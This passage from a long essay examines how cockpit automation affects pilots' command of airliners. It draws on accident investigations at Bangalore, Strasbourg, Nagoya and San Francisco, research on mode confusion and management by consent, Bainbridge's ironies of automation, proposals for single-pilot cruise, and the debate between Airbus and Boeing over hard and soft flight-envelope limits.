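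Bhat could not establish why the mode had engaged, because the flight recorder did not store the altitude that the pilots had selected. The Indian government thought that Gopujkar had most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical speed knob, and so selected an altitude of 700 feet above sea level, which is far below the ground at Bangalore. If so, the automation changed to idle/open descent because the selected altitude was lower than the aircraft, and neither pilot had intended the change.

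Any confusion about the active mode was brief. Gopujkar told Fernandez that he was in idle/open descent. The pilots then looked for the cause and checked the flight directors, which display steering guidance to each pilot. On this aircraft the autothrottle would stay in its selected mode unless both flight directors were off, and one of them stayed on. Meanwhile an automatic voice called out 400, 300 and 200 feet.

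Bhat calculated that the crew could have prevented the crash by pushing the thrust levers fully forward as late as nine seconds before impact. They acted too late, and an automatic protection that adds power when the wing approaches a stall also activated too late. The aircraft hit a golf course about 2,300 feet short of the runway, bounced, struck an embankment and burned. Ninety-two people died. Billings, who did not have the official report, reported 94 deaths.

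Bhat gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to realize the gravity of the situation and move the throttles, "in spite of knowing that the plane was in idle/open descent mode." A mode error in Norman's sense can therefore account for only the first part of the accident. After that, the pilots knew which mode the plane was in but did not act on its effect on their speed. Sarter and Woods's broader term fits this later failure better. The accident is poor evidence of lost manual skill, since pushing two levers forward takes very little skill.

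Bhat also examined what the pilots could see. The Indian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Indian Airlines Accident Report*, which lists his findings with the government's comments, includes several about the design of the cockpit:

- The display showed idle/open descent in green, although the mode was dangerous so close to the ground.
- The crew received no warning when the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle.
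- The thrust levers stayed still when the autothrottle changed the power, so the pilots could find out the actual thrust only by reading it from a screen.

These findings support Billings's demand for better information. But the most important information, the low speed, was in front of both pilots, on a display that Bhat thought was excellent and hard to mistake. The government attributed the accident mainly to the pilots' failure to monitor the speed, and referred the questions about color and levers to Airbus. It added that a conference of A320 operators had supported the fixed levers. Airbus did change the automation to resume holding the airspeed if an aircraft became too slow on final approach. Bhat also recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that turns up and down, which would be harder to mistake for the altitude knob.

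### Strasbourg, 1992

Billings published his principles in August 1991, so the two later accidents could influence only his restatements of 1996 and 1997. In the first, Air Inter flight 148, another A320, crashed on the night of January 20, 1992. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) contains the findings of a commission that investigated the crash for almost two years.

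The crew had expected to follow radio beams down toward one end of the runway at Strasbourg, then circle and land from the other end. When the controller warned of a delay, the captain decided to approach the second end instead. The aircraft was too high and too fast to go straight in, so the crew said they would fly the full procedure, heading away from the runway and then turning back. The controller offered to shorten this by guiding them with radar. On this approach, a radio beacon gave the aircraft's direction and distance but no slope to follow, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. During his briefing, the captain correctly worked out that the published slope was an angle of 3.3 degrees.

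A single button on the A320 switched between two ways of setting a descent. The pilot could select a heading and a vertical speed, or a ground track and a descent angle. Air Inter's procedures required the second setting before the last turn, but the commission thought the captain might have put off the change because the controller was giving the crew headings to fly. It found that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the heading and vertical speed mode until the crash.

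The aircraft began its descent at about 5,000 feet and settled at 3,300 feet per minute. The rate for a slope of 3.3 degrees depends on speed over the ground:

feet per minute = knots × 101.3 × tan 3.3°

The factor 101.3 converts knots to feet per minute, and tan 3.3° is about 0.0577. The commission gave a speed of 190 knots at impact. If that was also the speed over the ground, the planned slope required

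190 × 101.3 × 0.0577 ≈ 1,110 feet per minute

The aircraft was therefore descending at about three times the correct rate. A headwind of 20 knots would reduce the correct rate to about 990 feet per minute. Other accounts give a figure of four times, based on the correct rate at a normal landing speed. At 140 knots, the formula gives about 820 feet per minute, close to the 800 in RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The aircraft lost about 2,400 feet in the 58 seconds between the start of the descent and the crash, compared with about 1,100 on the planned slope. It hit a wooded mountainside at 2,620 feet.

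Both pilots spent most of that minute dealing with the turn toward the runway, which had been too tight, and the co-pilot kept telling the captain how to correct it. The vertical speed needle was at the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet per minute, and both the needle and the vertical speed figure had turned amber, but neither pilot mentioned them. The captain did notice that the airspeed was high, and extended the airbrakes without asking why it was rising. Sixteen seconds before impact, he said they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend. The commission inferred that he was starting to worry about height but still did not know the rate of descent, since otherwise he would have reacted at once.

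Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which might have prevented the crash. According to FlightGlobal, the French authorities did not yet require one, and Air Inter had chosen not to install one because the systems produced many false alarms. Rudisill mentions an apparently similar mistake on an approach to San Diego in 1990, when the warning system alerted the pilots in time for them to take over.

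People often cite Strasbourg as the standard example of mode confusion, but the commission was less certain. It kept three explanations:

1. The captain set 3.3 for an angle while the autopilot was still in vertical speed mode. He might have forgotten to press the button that changed modes, or pressed an identical button that changed the units of altitude.
2. He meant to use vertical speed, but absent-mindedly set the number from his briefing.
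3. He made the right selections, and a fault in the control panel or its link to the autopilot changed them.

Only the first explanation is mode confusion in the strict sense. In the second, the captain knew the mode but entered the wrong value, and in the third, the equipment failed. The commission considered an equipment fault very improbable, at about one per million flying hours, but could not rule it out because it had confirmed three such faults in one aircraft. It did not choose between the first two explanations.

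The commission was more certain that the crew had failed to detect a major error after the descent began, since all three explanations require this. The pilots were new to the A320. The captain had flown it for about 160 hours and the co-pilot for about 60. The commission cited data in which accidents were most frequent among pilots with 100 to 700 hours on a type, peaking at 250. It also thought that highly automated aircraft took longer to learn, because pilots have more functions to master and feel less of what the aircraft is doing.

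The commission could not show that the cockpit layout had caused this accident. It did find that pilots made many errors of this type in A320 training, and that a significant number persisted in airline service. It therefore judged that the design of the controls could have contributed, since it made mix-ups more likely and the main flight display made them hard to catch. A confusing control can increase errors across thousands of flights even if nobody can prove that it caused the error on one of them. The commission recommended that the display show the selected vertical speed or angle, and Airbus has since changed the interface.

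Norman's third remedy would have prevented the error in the commission's first explanation. If the two modes had required numbers in clearly different forms, such as 3.3 for an angle and 3300 for a speed, a captain who wanted an angle could not easily have commanded a dive by mistake.

### Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, China Airlines flight 140 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. The aircraft was an Airbus A300-600R, an older design than the A320, with a conventional control column. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission describes the sequence of events, which took 100 seconds.

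At about 1,070 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The automation changed to go-around mode and increased the power, and the aircraft leveled off above its approach path. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to disengage it. He then told him to correct the descent and warned him twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The first officer pushed the column forward.

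Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, the pilots engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot clearly stated a reason on the cockpit recording. The autopilots were still in go-around mode, so they commanded a climb while the first officer was trying to make the aircraft descend.

The first officer and the autopilots were moving different control surfaces. The first officer's column moved the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the tail. The autopilots moved the whole horizontal stabilizer, which the elevators are attached to. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit. As long as the first officer kept pushing, the two roughly canceled out and the aircraft continued toward the runway. The approach looked slightly awkward, but the aircraft was now set to pitch up violently.

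The captain took the controls at about 510 feet. Nine seconds later he called out about the go lever, and the power increased sharply. Increasing the power of engines mounted under the wings pushes the nose up, and the stabilizer was already pushing it up. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled at about 1,800 feet above the ground and crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died and the other seven were seriously injured.

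The investigators had much better evidence about the mode here than at Strasbourg. The recorders showed that the autopilot was in go-around mode, and the captain had said so. It is less clear what the pilots believed. Rudisill suggests that they may have thought they had disconnected the autopilot and were flying manually. A strong push on the column would have disconnected the A300's autopilot in many conditions, but not in go-around mode. The designers meant this to prevent accidental disconnection near the ground. A pilot who had learned the usual rule would therefore have been wrong in this mode. The push is also an example of an input whose effect depends on the mode, since in go-around the autopilot used the stabilizer to oppose it.

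The captain had full legal authority throughout the approach. He used it to order the first officer to disengage the mode, and later to take over. Neither action gave him control, because he did not deal with the position of the stabilizer, and there is no sign that he knew about it. The accident fits Billings's distinction between having command and exercising it effectively. It is also stronger evidence than Bangalore for Billings's requirement that pilots be informed, because at Bangalore the falling speed was plainly displayed.

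According to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*, investigators attributed the accident to deficiencies in the flight-control computers' design as well as to pilot error and poor training. Airbus had some warning of the problem from a 1991 incident in Moscow, where another crew pushed against an autopilot that was carrying out a go-around and went through a series of extreme pitch changes before disconnecting it. In 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing on the column, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

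### The FAA's 1996 review

After Nagoya, the FAA formed a Human Factors Team to study how crews interact with automation in modern airliners. European regulators took part, and outside researchers advised. The team published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* in June 1996, a few months after Billings restated his principles for NASA and a month before the Japanese investigators finished their report.

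The team found that pilots did not always understand what the automation could do, how its modes worked or when to use it, and that different pilots made different choices in similar circumstances. Pilots also lost track of the situation, including the active mode, the aircraft's path and its energy (its combination of speed and height). All three accidents fit this description. The crews lost track of energy at Bangalore, of the path at Strasbourg, and of what the autopilot was doing with the tail at Nagoya.

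The team found these weaknesses to varying degrees across the aircraft it studied, regardless of who built or operated them and whether a particular type had crashed. This mattered because all three crashes involved Airbus aircraft, and someone who read only the accident reports might have concluded that Airbus's designs were the whole problem. The team traced the weaknesses to the aviation system more generally. Designers, airlines and regulators did not communicate enough, and the people who designed and certified cockpits lacked good methods for predicting how pilots would behave in them.

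Its 51 recommendations covered design, certification and training. One was that manuals and courses should tell pilots clearly when an autopilot or autothrottle would engage, disengage or change modes. This would help with automatic mode changes if pilots could remember the rules under pressure. It would have been less help to the captain at Strasbourg, who may have known the rules but forgotten to press a button.

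The review was closer to Billings's practical requirements than to his premise that responsibility for the flight entitles pilots to command their automation. A regulator could accept that pilots need to understand the automation without accepting that premise. Mode confusion is dangerous no matter who is responsible for the flight, so such accidents support the demand for information more directly than they support his argument from fairness.

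### Asiana flight 214, 2013

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather. Three of the 307 people aboard died. As at Bangalore, an experienced pilot was flying under supervision, this time while training as a captain on the 777.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft was too high and that the pilot tried to descend faster by selecting a mode that flies toward the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This caused the autothrottle to change to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and no longer controls the speed.

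The pilot believed the autothrottle would still maintain the airspeed. It usually did, and on the 777 it could even switch itself on when the aircraft became too slow, but it did neither in HOLD mode. The speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target. The crew tried to abandon the landing from less than 100 feet up, too late to clear the seawall.

Asiana 214 involved two of the routes to confusion. The pilot selected a mode whose effect he did not foresee, then moved the levers, which caused another change he did not intend. The display showed HOLD, but nobody on the flight deck acted on it. The Safety Board's probable cause included the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in going around. The Board listed the complexity of the automation, Boeing's inadequate description of it, and Asiana's training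 as contributing factors, and said these had made a mode error more likely. Its conclusion about modes is therefore firmer than the French commission's. The pilot survived, and investigators could ask him what he had expected.

The accident also complicates one of the lessons from Bangalore. Boeing's thrust levers move with the autothrottle, so pilots can see and feel changes in power. On flight 214 the levers stayed at idle and correctly indicated the thrust, but the crew still did not respond in time. Moving levers may help, but they are not enough for a pilot who expects the automation to restore power.

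Two months after the crash, a working group advising the FAA published a study of how pilots manage an aircraft's flight path. Gawron quotes its finding that "autopilot mode confusion errors continue to occur," along with a warning that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and may be reluctant to intervene. The finding doesn't include a rate, so it doesn't show whether the errors had become rarer since 1996. But pilots and designers had known about the problem for more than twenty years by then, and clearer displays and better-documented modes had not eliminated it.

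## What keeps a pilot informed and involved

The cockpit of Asiana flight 214 displayed the active mode, but the pilots were not informed in the sense Billings's argument requires. A pilot is informed if she knows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A display can help only if she looks at it and understands the automation well enough to interpret what she sees.

A pilot is involved if she has tasks that affect the flight and that she considers relevant to it. These tasks may take little work, such as checking the remaining fuel every half hour on an ocean crossing and deciding whether to change the plan. A pilot who spends part of a descent retyping an entry that the flight computer keeps rejecting is busy, but she learns little about where the aircraft is going. Billings expected pilots to resent and find ways around tasks that existed only to check that they were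 still in the cockpit.

### What pilots reported

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) describes a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In a glass cockpit, screens replace most of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. About 55 percent of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20 percent agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*).

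The surprises probably did not come mainly from broken equipment. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a short summary of his findings, reports that the equipment worked as advertised and was highly reliable. It had reduced the physical work of flying but demanded more planning, choosing and monitoring.

Sarter and Woods sent the same two statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asked them to describe the surprises, and received 135 replies (15 percent). Of the pilots who replied, 67 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the true percentages could be lower. The descriptions are more useful than the percentages because they show what kind of knowledge was missing.

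The largest group of problems involved vertical navigation, in which the flight management system calculates the climb or descent and controls the aircraft along it. In one case, a controller had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not enter the new cruising altitude in the computer. They did not know that, with the old altitude still entered, the computer would not start the descent at the point shown on the display. When they reached that point, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent, the aircraft was above its planned path, and the computer made it descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path.

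Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, if a pilot selected too steep a climb or descent, the automation could change modes to protect the airspeed, which could change the vertical speed dramatically.

Experience with glass cockpits seemed to help. Of the 104 pilots who had not flown one before the 737-300, 54 percent said there were modes or features they did not understand, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had. The second group is small, and its members may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that pilots can learn much of what they need. But the journalist David Learmount, writing about the FAA's 1996 review, reported that most pilots said they learned to handle the automation mainly on the job, and that it took about a year of airline flying to become competent.

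### What pilots knew in a simulator

Surveys depend on pilots noticing what they do not know, so Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator, in a study they published in 1994. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers had built the flight around problems from their earlier work, and they asked the pilots questions at quiet moments.

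Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in three unusual situations.

In the first, the researchers asked the pilots, just before takeoff, how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On the 737-300, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers toward takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the levers back before then must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out, and only three of them realized the omission when asked about it directly. Of the four who included the step, one thought it was simply standard procedure. The pilots were describing an aborted takeoff rather than performing one, and some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but a pilot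 who does not expect the levers to move may not be ready to do so.

The researchers also asked how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a new heading and altitude to avoid traffic. Once the aircraft was following the radio beams to the runway, there were three ways. Three pilots knew all of them, seven knew none, and another seven gave some methods that would work and some that would not. The survey had already turned up a real crew in this position, who tried two other modes, found that neither would engage, and finally turned off all the automatic flight systems. They kept command of the aircraft without understanding the mode, but a pilot facing an imminent collision may not have time for failed attempts.

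Finally, with the aircraft at about 3,000 feet, the researchers switched off the beam that marks the slope down to the runway. The slope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking directly at the display, so a missing symbol is a poor warning.

Sarter and Woods thought that many of these pilots had inert knowledge, meaning they could recite a fact about the automation but could not apply it when they needed to. Their study shows that pilots can operate the system well on ordinary days despite serious gaps in their understanding, and that they have few chances to discover those gaps on such days. The study did not include pilots of older aircraft, so it cannot show that automation had made pilots worse informed overall.

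The two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation on the Airbus A320, published in 2000, and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems acted more independently and were more closely connected. A typical error on the older aircraft was giving the automation a wrong instruction, whereas A320 pilots were more likely to miss something the automation had started by itself.

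### Where pilots looked

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens investigated what pilots watch. Ten captains and ten first officers, all experienced on the Boeing 747-400, flew an hour-long trip in a simulator with several difficult events involving the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded what they did, and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation.

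The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indicators of how the automation was set. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. At other times they looked at the name of the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that showed too little about the automation and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

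A brighter or larger mode display would help a pilot who does not look at it, but not one who reads the name of the mode and misunderstands it. Looking mainly at speed and altitude is sensible up to a point, because they keep the aircraft safe. At Bangalore and San Francisco, a crew that watched the airspeed could have caught the problem without knowing the mode. But a pilot who relies on airspeed finds out only after the aircraft has started to slow down, and knowing the mode would let her act sooner.

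Rudisill notes that one pilot can make a decision and program it into the flight computer without the change being obvious to the other pilot, who is then left out of the decision. Crews deal with this by announcing and cross-checking their entries, which takes discipline when both pilots are busy.

Together, the studies support Billings's claim that pilots need information, but cast doubt on a strong version of it. If command required full knowledge of what the automation would do next, most pilots in the 1994 study would not have been in command, yet airlines flew safely with pilots like them. A more realistic requirement is that pilots know enough to recognize trouble early and get the aircraft into a state they understand, if necessary by switching the automation off.

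### Consent and exception

Billings hoped that designers could keep pilots informed and involved by changing how the automation prompts them for instructions. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator objects. These are levels 5 and 6 on Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which the National Research Council reproduces. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the computer's suggestion before the computer carries it out.

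Most flight management systems in 1991 worked by exception, meaning they flew the whole programmed route unless the pilots changed it. The one contrary case Billings knew of was the A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot took an action to enable it. He liked the principle of requiring pilots to act first because it kept them informed of what the system was about to do and gave them a chance to stop it. He also thought the principle would become more important as computers began to make decisions, because pilots would need to monitor the computers closely for a long time before they could trust them.

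But he insisted that the consent had to be informed, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. For example, if a pilot has approved the same descent on 200 flights and it was correct every time, she may press the button on the next flight before checking the altitude.

Ten years later, Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001) tested whether pilots could give informed consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents in which they received a series of clearances from air traffic control and decided whether to let the automation carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, a clearance contained incompatible goals, and in others, the clearance made sense but the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the design of the display.

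The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Such extra actions are hard to catch. If a pilot approves a descent to 11,000 feet and the system also deletes a speed limit further along the route, she checks the new altitude, finds it correct, and has no reason to look at the speed limit.

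The result shows that relying on consent is circular. Billings held that pilots need information to be involved. Asking for their consent is meant to involve them, but it works only if they already know enough to judge what they are approving. A request for approval can draw a pilot's attention to a decision, but it cannot supply that knowledge. The display has to show everything the automation is about to change, and the pilot needs time to read it.

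Still, Olson and Sarter tested management by consent under different conditions and did not compare it with management by exception. Under exception, the same pilots would have had to find the same conflicts without anyone asking them to look.

Management by exception also makes it hard to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a future air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would handle only the exceptions. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the system and gave them incidents to resolve. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify overruling the aircraft, but if they waited for more, they had little time left to solve the problem. Management by consent avoids this dilemma, at least for actions the machine must propose in advance, because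 the operator doesn't have to justify an interruption.

Billings's guidelines relied on more than consent. He suggested that pilots might enter critical numbers, such as the approach speed, by hand instead of letting the computer look them up. Having them only verify the numbers would be quicker, he wrote, but perhaps less effective. He also reported an airline's suggestion that long-haul crews be given tools to replan the flight along the way to save fuel. That would give them meaningful work during cruise, when they have the least to do.

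### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a more basic difficulty in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants, but also had pilots in mind. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Two important ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

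Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Her argument has several parts:

- **Manual skill.** People lose physical skills that they do not use. An operator who used to control a process well may be clumsy after years of monitoring it, and may have to take over just when something is wrong and the process needs unusually skillful control.
- **Knowledge.** People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a system behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who only watches gets little of this practice.
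- **The current situation.** Someone who has been controlling a process has a detailed picture of its present state and likely future. Someone who has to take over suddenly must build that picture first, which takes time.
- **Monitoring.** Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

People also have trouble checking a computer's decisions when engineers chose the computer because it decides faster or takes more into account than a person can. They cannot repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

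Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated system bring skills from the manual one, which their successors lack. So a system may look safer in its early years than it will be twenty years later, when all its operators have learned on the automated version.

A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues supports part of her argument. Sixteen airline pilots flew a 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that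 what a pilot thinks about while supervising also matters, which fits Billings's emphasis on involvement better than a simple demand for more hand-flying.

Bainbridge did not show that automation necessarily makes pilots incapable of taking command, so her argument does not defeat Billings's doctrine. She herself proposed remedies, including regular manual control and practice on simulators, and airlines have used both. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that United required its 767 pilots to fly by hand at least some of the time to keep up their skills.

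But the remedies are expensive. According to the same report, airlines had bought the 757 and 767 partly because their computers would save fuel and labor, and airline officials agreed that the savings disappeared when pilots flew by hand. Simulator time also costs money, and Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most operator training.

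Suppose an airline operates a million flights a year and spends $10 million a year on having pilots practice taking over when automation fails. If pilots have to rescue one flight in 100,000, the airline spends $1 million on practice for each rescue. If better automation reduces this to one flight in 10 million, a rescue happens about once every ten years, and the airline spends $100 million on practice for each one. The pilot who has to perform the rescue needs the practice just as much, but the airline will find it much harder to justify.

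The airline is still obliged to pay for this practice under Billings's fairness argument. If the airline and the law hold a captain responsible for a flight she has to rescue, it would be unfair to deny her the practice she needs to rescue it.

Training cannot prepare a pilot for the details of a failure that nobody has foreseen, although she can practice general skills, such as flying with misleading instruments. It also cannot give her more time when she needs thirty seconds to understand a situation and has only five. In such cases the designer has to provide earlier warning or build a system that does not depend on the pilot to rescue it. Billings wanted displays to show worrying trends before any value became dangerous, which would give pilots more time.

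Sarter and Woods thought pilots should practice managing transitions between modes in realistic situations, and should keep training after they qualified so that they could find the gaps that routine flying hides. They also wanted displays to show pilots their available options when they had to intervene quickly. These measures address Bainbridge's points about skill and knowledge fairly well, but they do less to address her point about monitoring, because even an excellently trained pilot has to stay attentive through hours in which almost nothing happens.

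### One pilot in cruise

Some manufacturers want one pilot to do that monitoring alone. On the longest flights, airlines now carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations, such a flight could carry only two. Both would be at the controls for takeoff, climb, descent and landing, but they would take turns resting during cruise.

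Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on a version of this for the A350. The aircraft can already descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure, one of the emergencies in cruise that give a crew the least time to respond. Manufacturers argue that such automation could handle the first moments of an emergency while the lone pilot wakes her colleague. Airlines would save on crew costs, and supporters argue that pilots could also get longer periods of rest.

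The pilots' unions oppose the idea, and in 2023 ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the international federation of pilots' associations formed a coalition against it. They argue that a second pilot who is awake catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and can take over immediately if the first becomes ill, and that the main motive for the change is to save money. Unions have an interest in how many pilots airlines employ, and in 1980 they opposed some two-pilot aircraft that turned out to be safe. That case is only partly comparable, because after the flight engineer was removed there were still two people who could each fly the aircraft and check the other. Under this change, nobody else would be awake to check the pilot.

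The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that these operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The problems included a lone pilot becoming incapacitated or drowsy, the loss of cross-checking, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the difficulty of arranging toilet breaks without leaving the controls unattended.

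These findings closely match the two conditions for command. The lone pilot is on duty for the least involving part of the flight, with no colleague to talk to. The resting pilot is uninformed by design, and if an alarm wakes her, she must work out what the automation is doing while still groggy. She may also be the pilot in command, who remains legally responsible for the flight while asleep. Captains already rest on long flights, but they leave two pilots at the controls.

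The study found that one-pilot cruise had not been proven as safe as current operations, but did not establish that it would be less safe. Regulators reasonably put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard. After the study, EASA turned to more advanced cockpits that could first support two pilots.

In 2026, international and US rules still require at least two pilots in an airline crew. Pilots may leave the controls briefly, so one pilot is sometimes alone for a few minutes, but the proposal would leave one alone for hours. To justify it, a manufacturer would need, among other things, a reliable way to detect when the lone pilot has stopped paying attention. The manufacturer would again face Billings's problem of telling a deliberate decision to do nothing from a lapse, in a phase of flight when doing nothing is usually correct.

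## When automation may overrule the pilot

Even an informed, attentive pilot can attempt something the aircraft's software prevents. Airbus has built fixed limits into the controls of its airliners since the A320, whereas Boeing lets pilots override the 777's limits by applying enough force to the controls. Both companies say that pilots are in command, but they disagree about whether command includes being able to stall the aircraft or overload its structure.

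### What happens when a pilot pulls too hard

Suppose a captain is descending in cloud when the ground proximity warning sounds, and she pulls the controls all the way back. This can overload the wings, because pulling up makes them carry more than the aircraft's weight. Engineers measure this load in G, with 1 G in level flight. Pulling back also increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if that angle gets too large.

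When the captain of a fly-by-wire Airbus pulls the stick fully back and everything is working, the flight-control computers raise the nose but keep the load from exceeding 2.5 G, the design load of the structure. According to Aviation Today (1999), they also retract the speed brakes and apply takeoff thrust. As the aircraft slows, they hold the wing near the angle that gives the most lift, just short of a stall, even if the captain keeps the stick fully back.

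In a Boeing 777, warnings go off as the pilot approaches a limit, and the control column becomes harder to pull. If she pulls harder, the computers carry out her command, even if the result is 4 G or a stall. She can also press a single guarded switch to take direct control of the surfaces on the wings and tail.

Airbus (2023) says its protections are meant to allow "the best aircraft performance and control authority while minimising the risk of over ..." Boeing (2000), in a press release promoting its cockpits to airlines, said it believed that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane." The magazine Airways describes Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain."

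Airbus (2017) also promised, in slides for a safety seminar, that the crew can always take over from the automation. That is true of the autopilot, but envelope protection still applies after the pilot switches the autopilot off. A crew can remove the hard limits by turning off some of the flight-control computers, although Airbus provides no single switch for this. Certain combinations of failures also remove them.

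### Billings's case for soft limits

Billings favored soft limits because he thought a hard limit gives ultimate command to the designer instead of the pilot. Rudisill makes a similar point about envelope protection, which restricts the crew even in an emergency.

Billings drew the comparison partly from fighter aircraft. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let pilots go further but gradually became harder to handle. The chief test pilot of the company that built the MiG-29 said its approach took more effort but let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative. Among airliners, Billings pointed to the MD-11, whose pilots could override its protections by applying more force.

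He supported his view with two kinds of incident. In the first, the crew of a modern wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, much more steeply than airliners normally turn. In a level turn, the load depends on the bank angle:

load in G = 1 / cos(bank angle)

A 50-degree turn produces about 1.6 G. The A320's hard limit is 67 degrees, or about 2.6 G, so its computers would have allowed this turn. The 777's bank protection begins at 35 degrees, so its pilot would have had to work against extra force. The incident is a good reason to let pilots go well beyond normal operation, but it doesn't show that the final limit should be soft.

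The second kind of incident is better evidence. Billings wrote that several crews had exceeded the legal load limits and that nearly all had recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Hard limits would have made those maneuvers impossible. Aviation Today cites the China Airlines 747 that dived over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew exceeded 5 G during the dive, tearing off large parts of the tail, but still landed in San Francisco.

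Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft designs for the pilots' union ALPA, drew the same lesson from such cases. He conceded that more than 3.8 G might break an aircraft, but added that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact." He wanted a button on the sidestick that pilots could press twice, for an extra half G each time.

John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have got into that dive, because its autopilot would have given up altitude to keep its speed. This is a good answer for that accident, but Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, and a pilot would most need the extra load in the ones they had missed.

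### The case for hard limits

Lauber argued from the case of a captain who sees a mountain ahead. An airline pilot can spend a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 G. If the limit is soft, this captain has to pull hard enough to miss the mountain without stalling, in a part of the envelope she hardly knows. A hard limit lets her pull all the way back at once. Lauber said that pilots lose less height this way, and that another 100 feet would have prevented the crash in most such accidents. He feared that Rogers's button would turn a near stall into a real one, and said there were no data to base training for it on.

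The two men were partly arguing about different limits. The load a wing can produce before it stalls depends roughly on the aircraft's speed compared with its stalling speed in level flight:

maximum load in G = (speed / stalling speed)²

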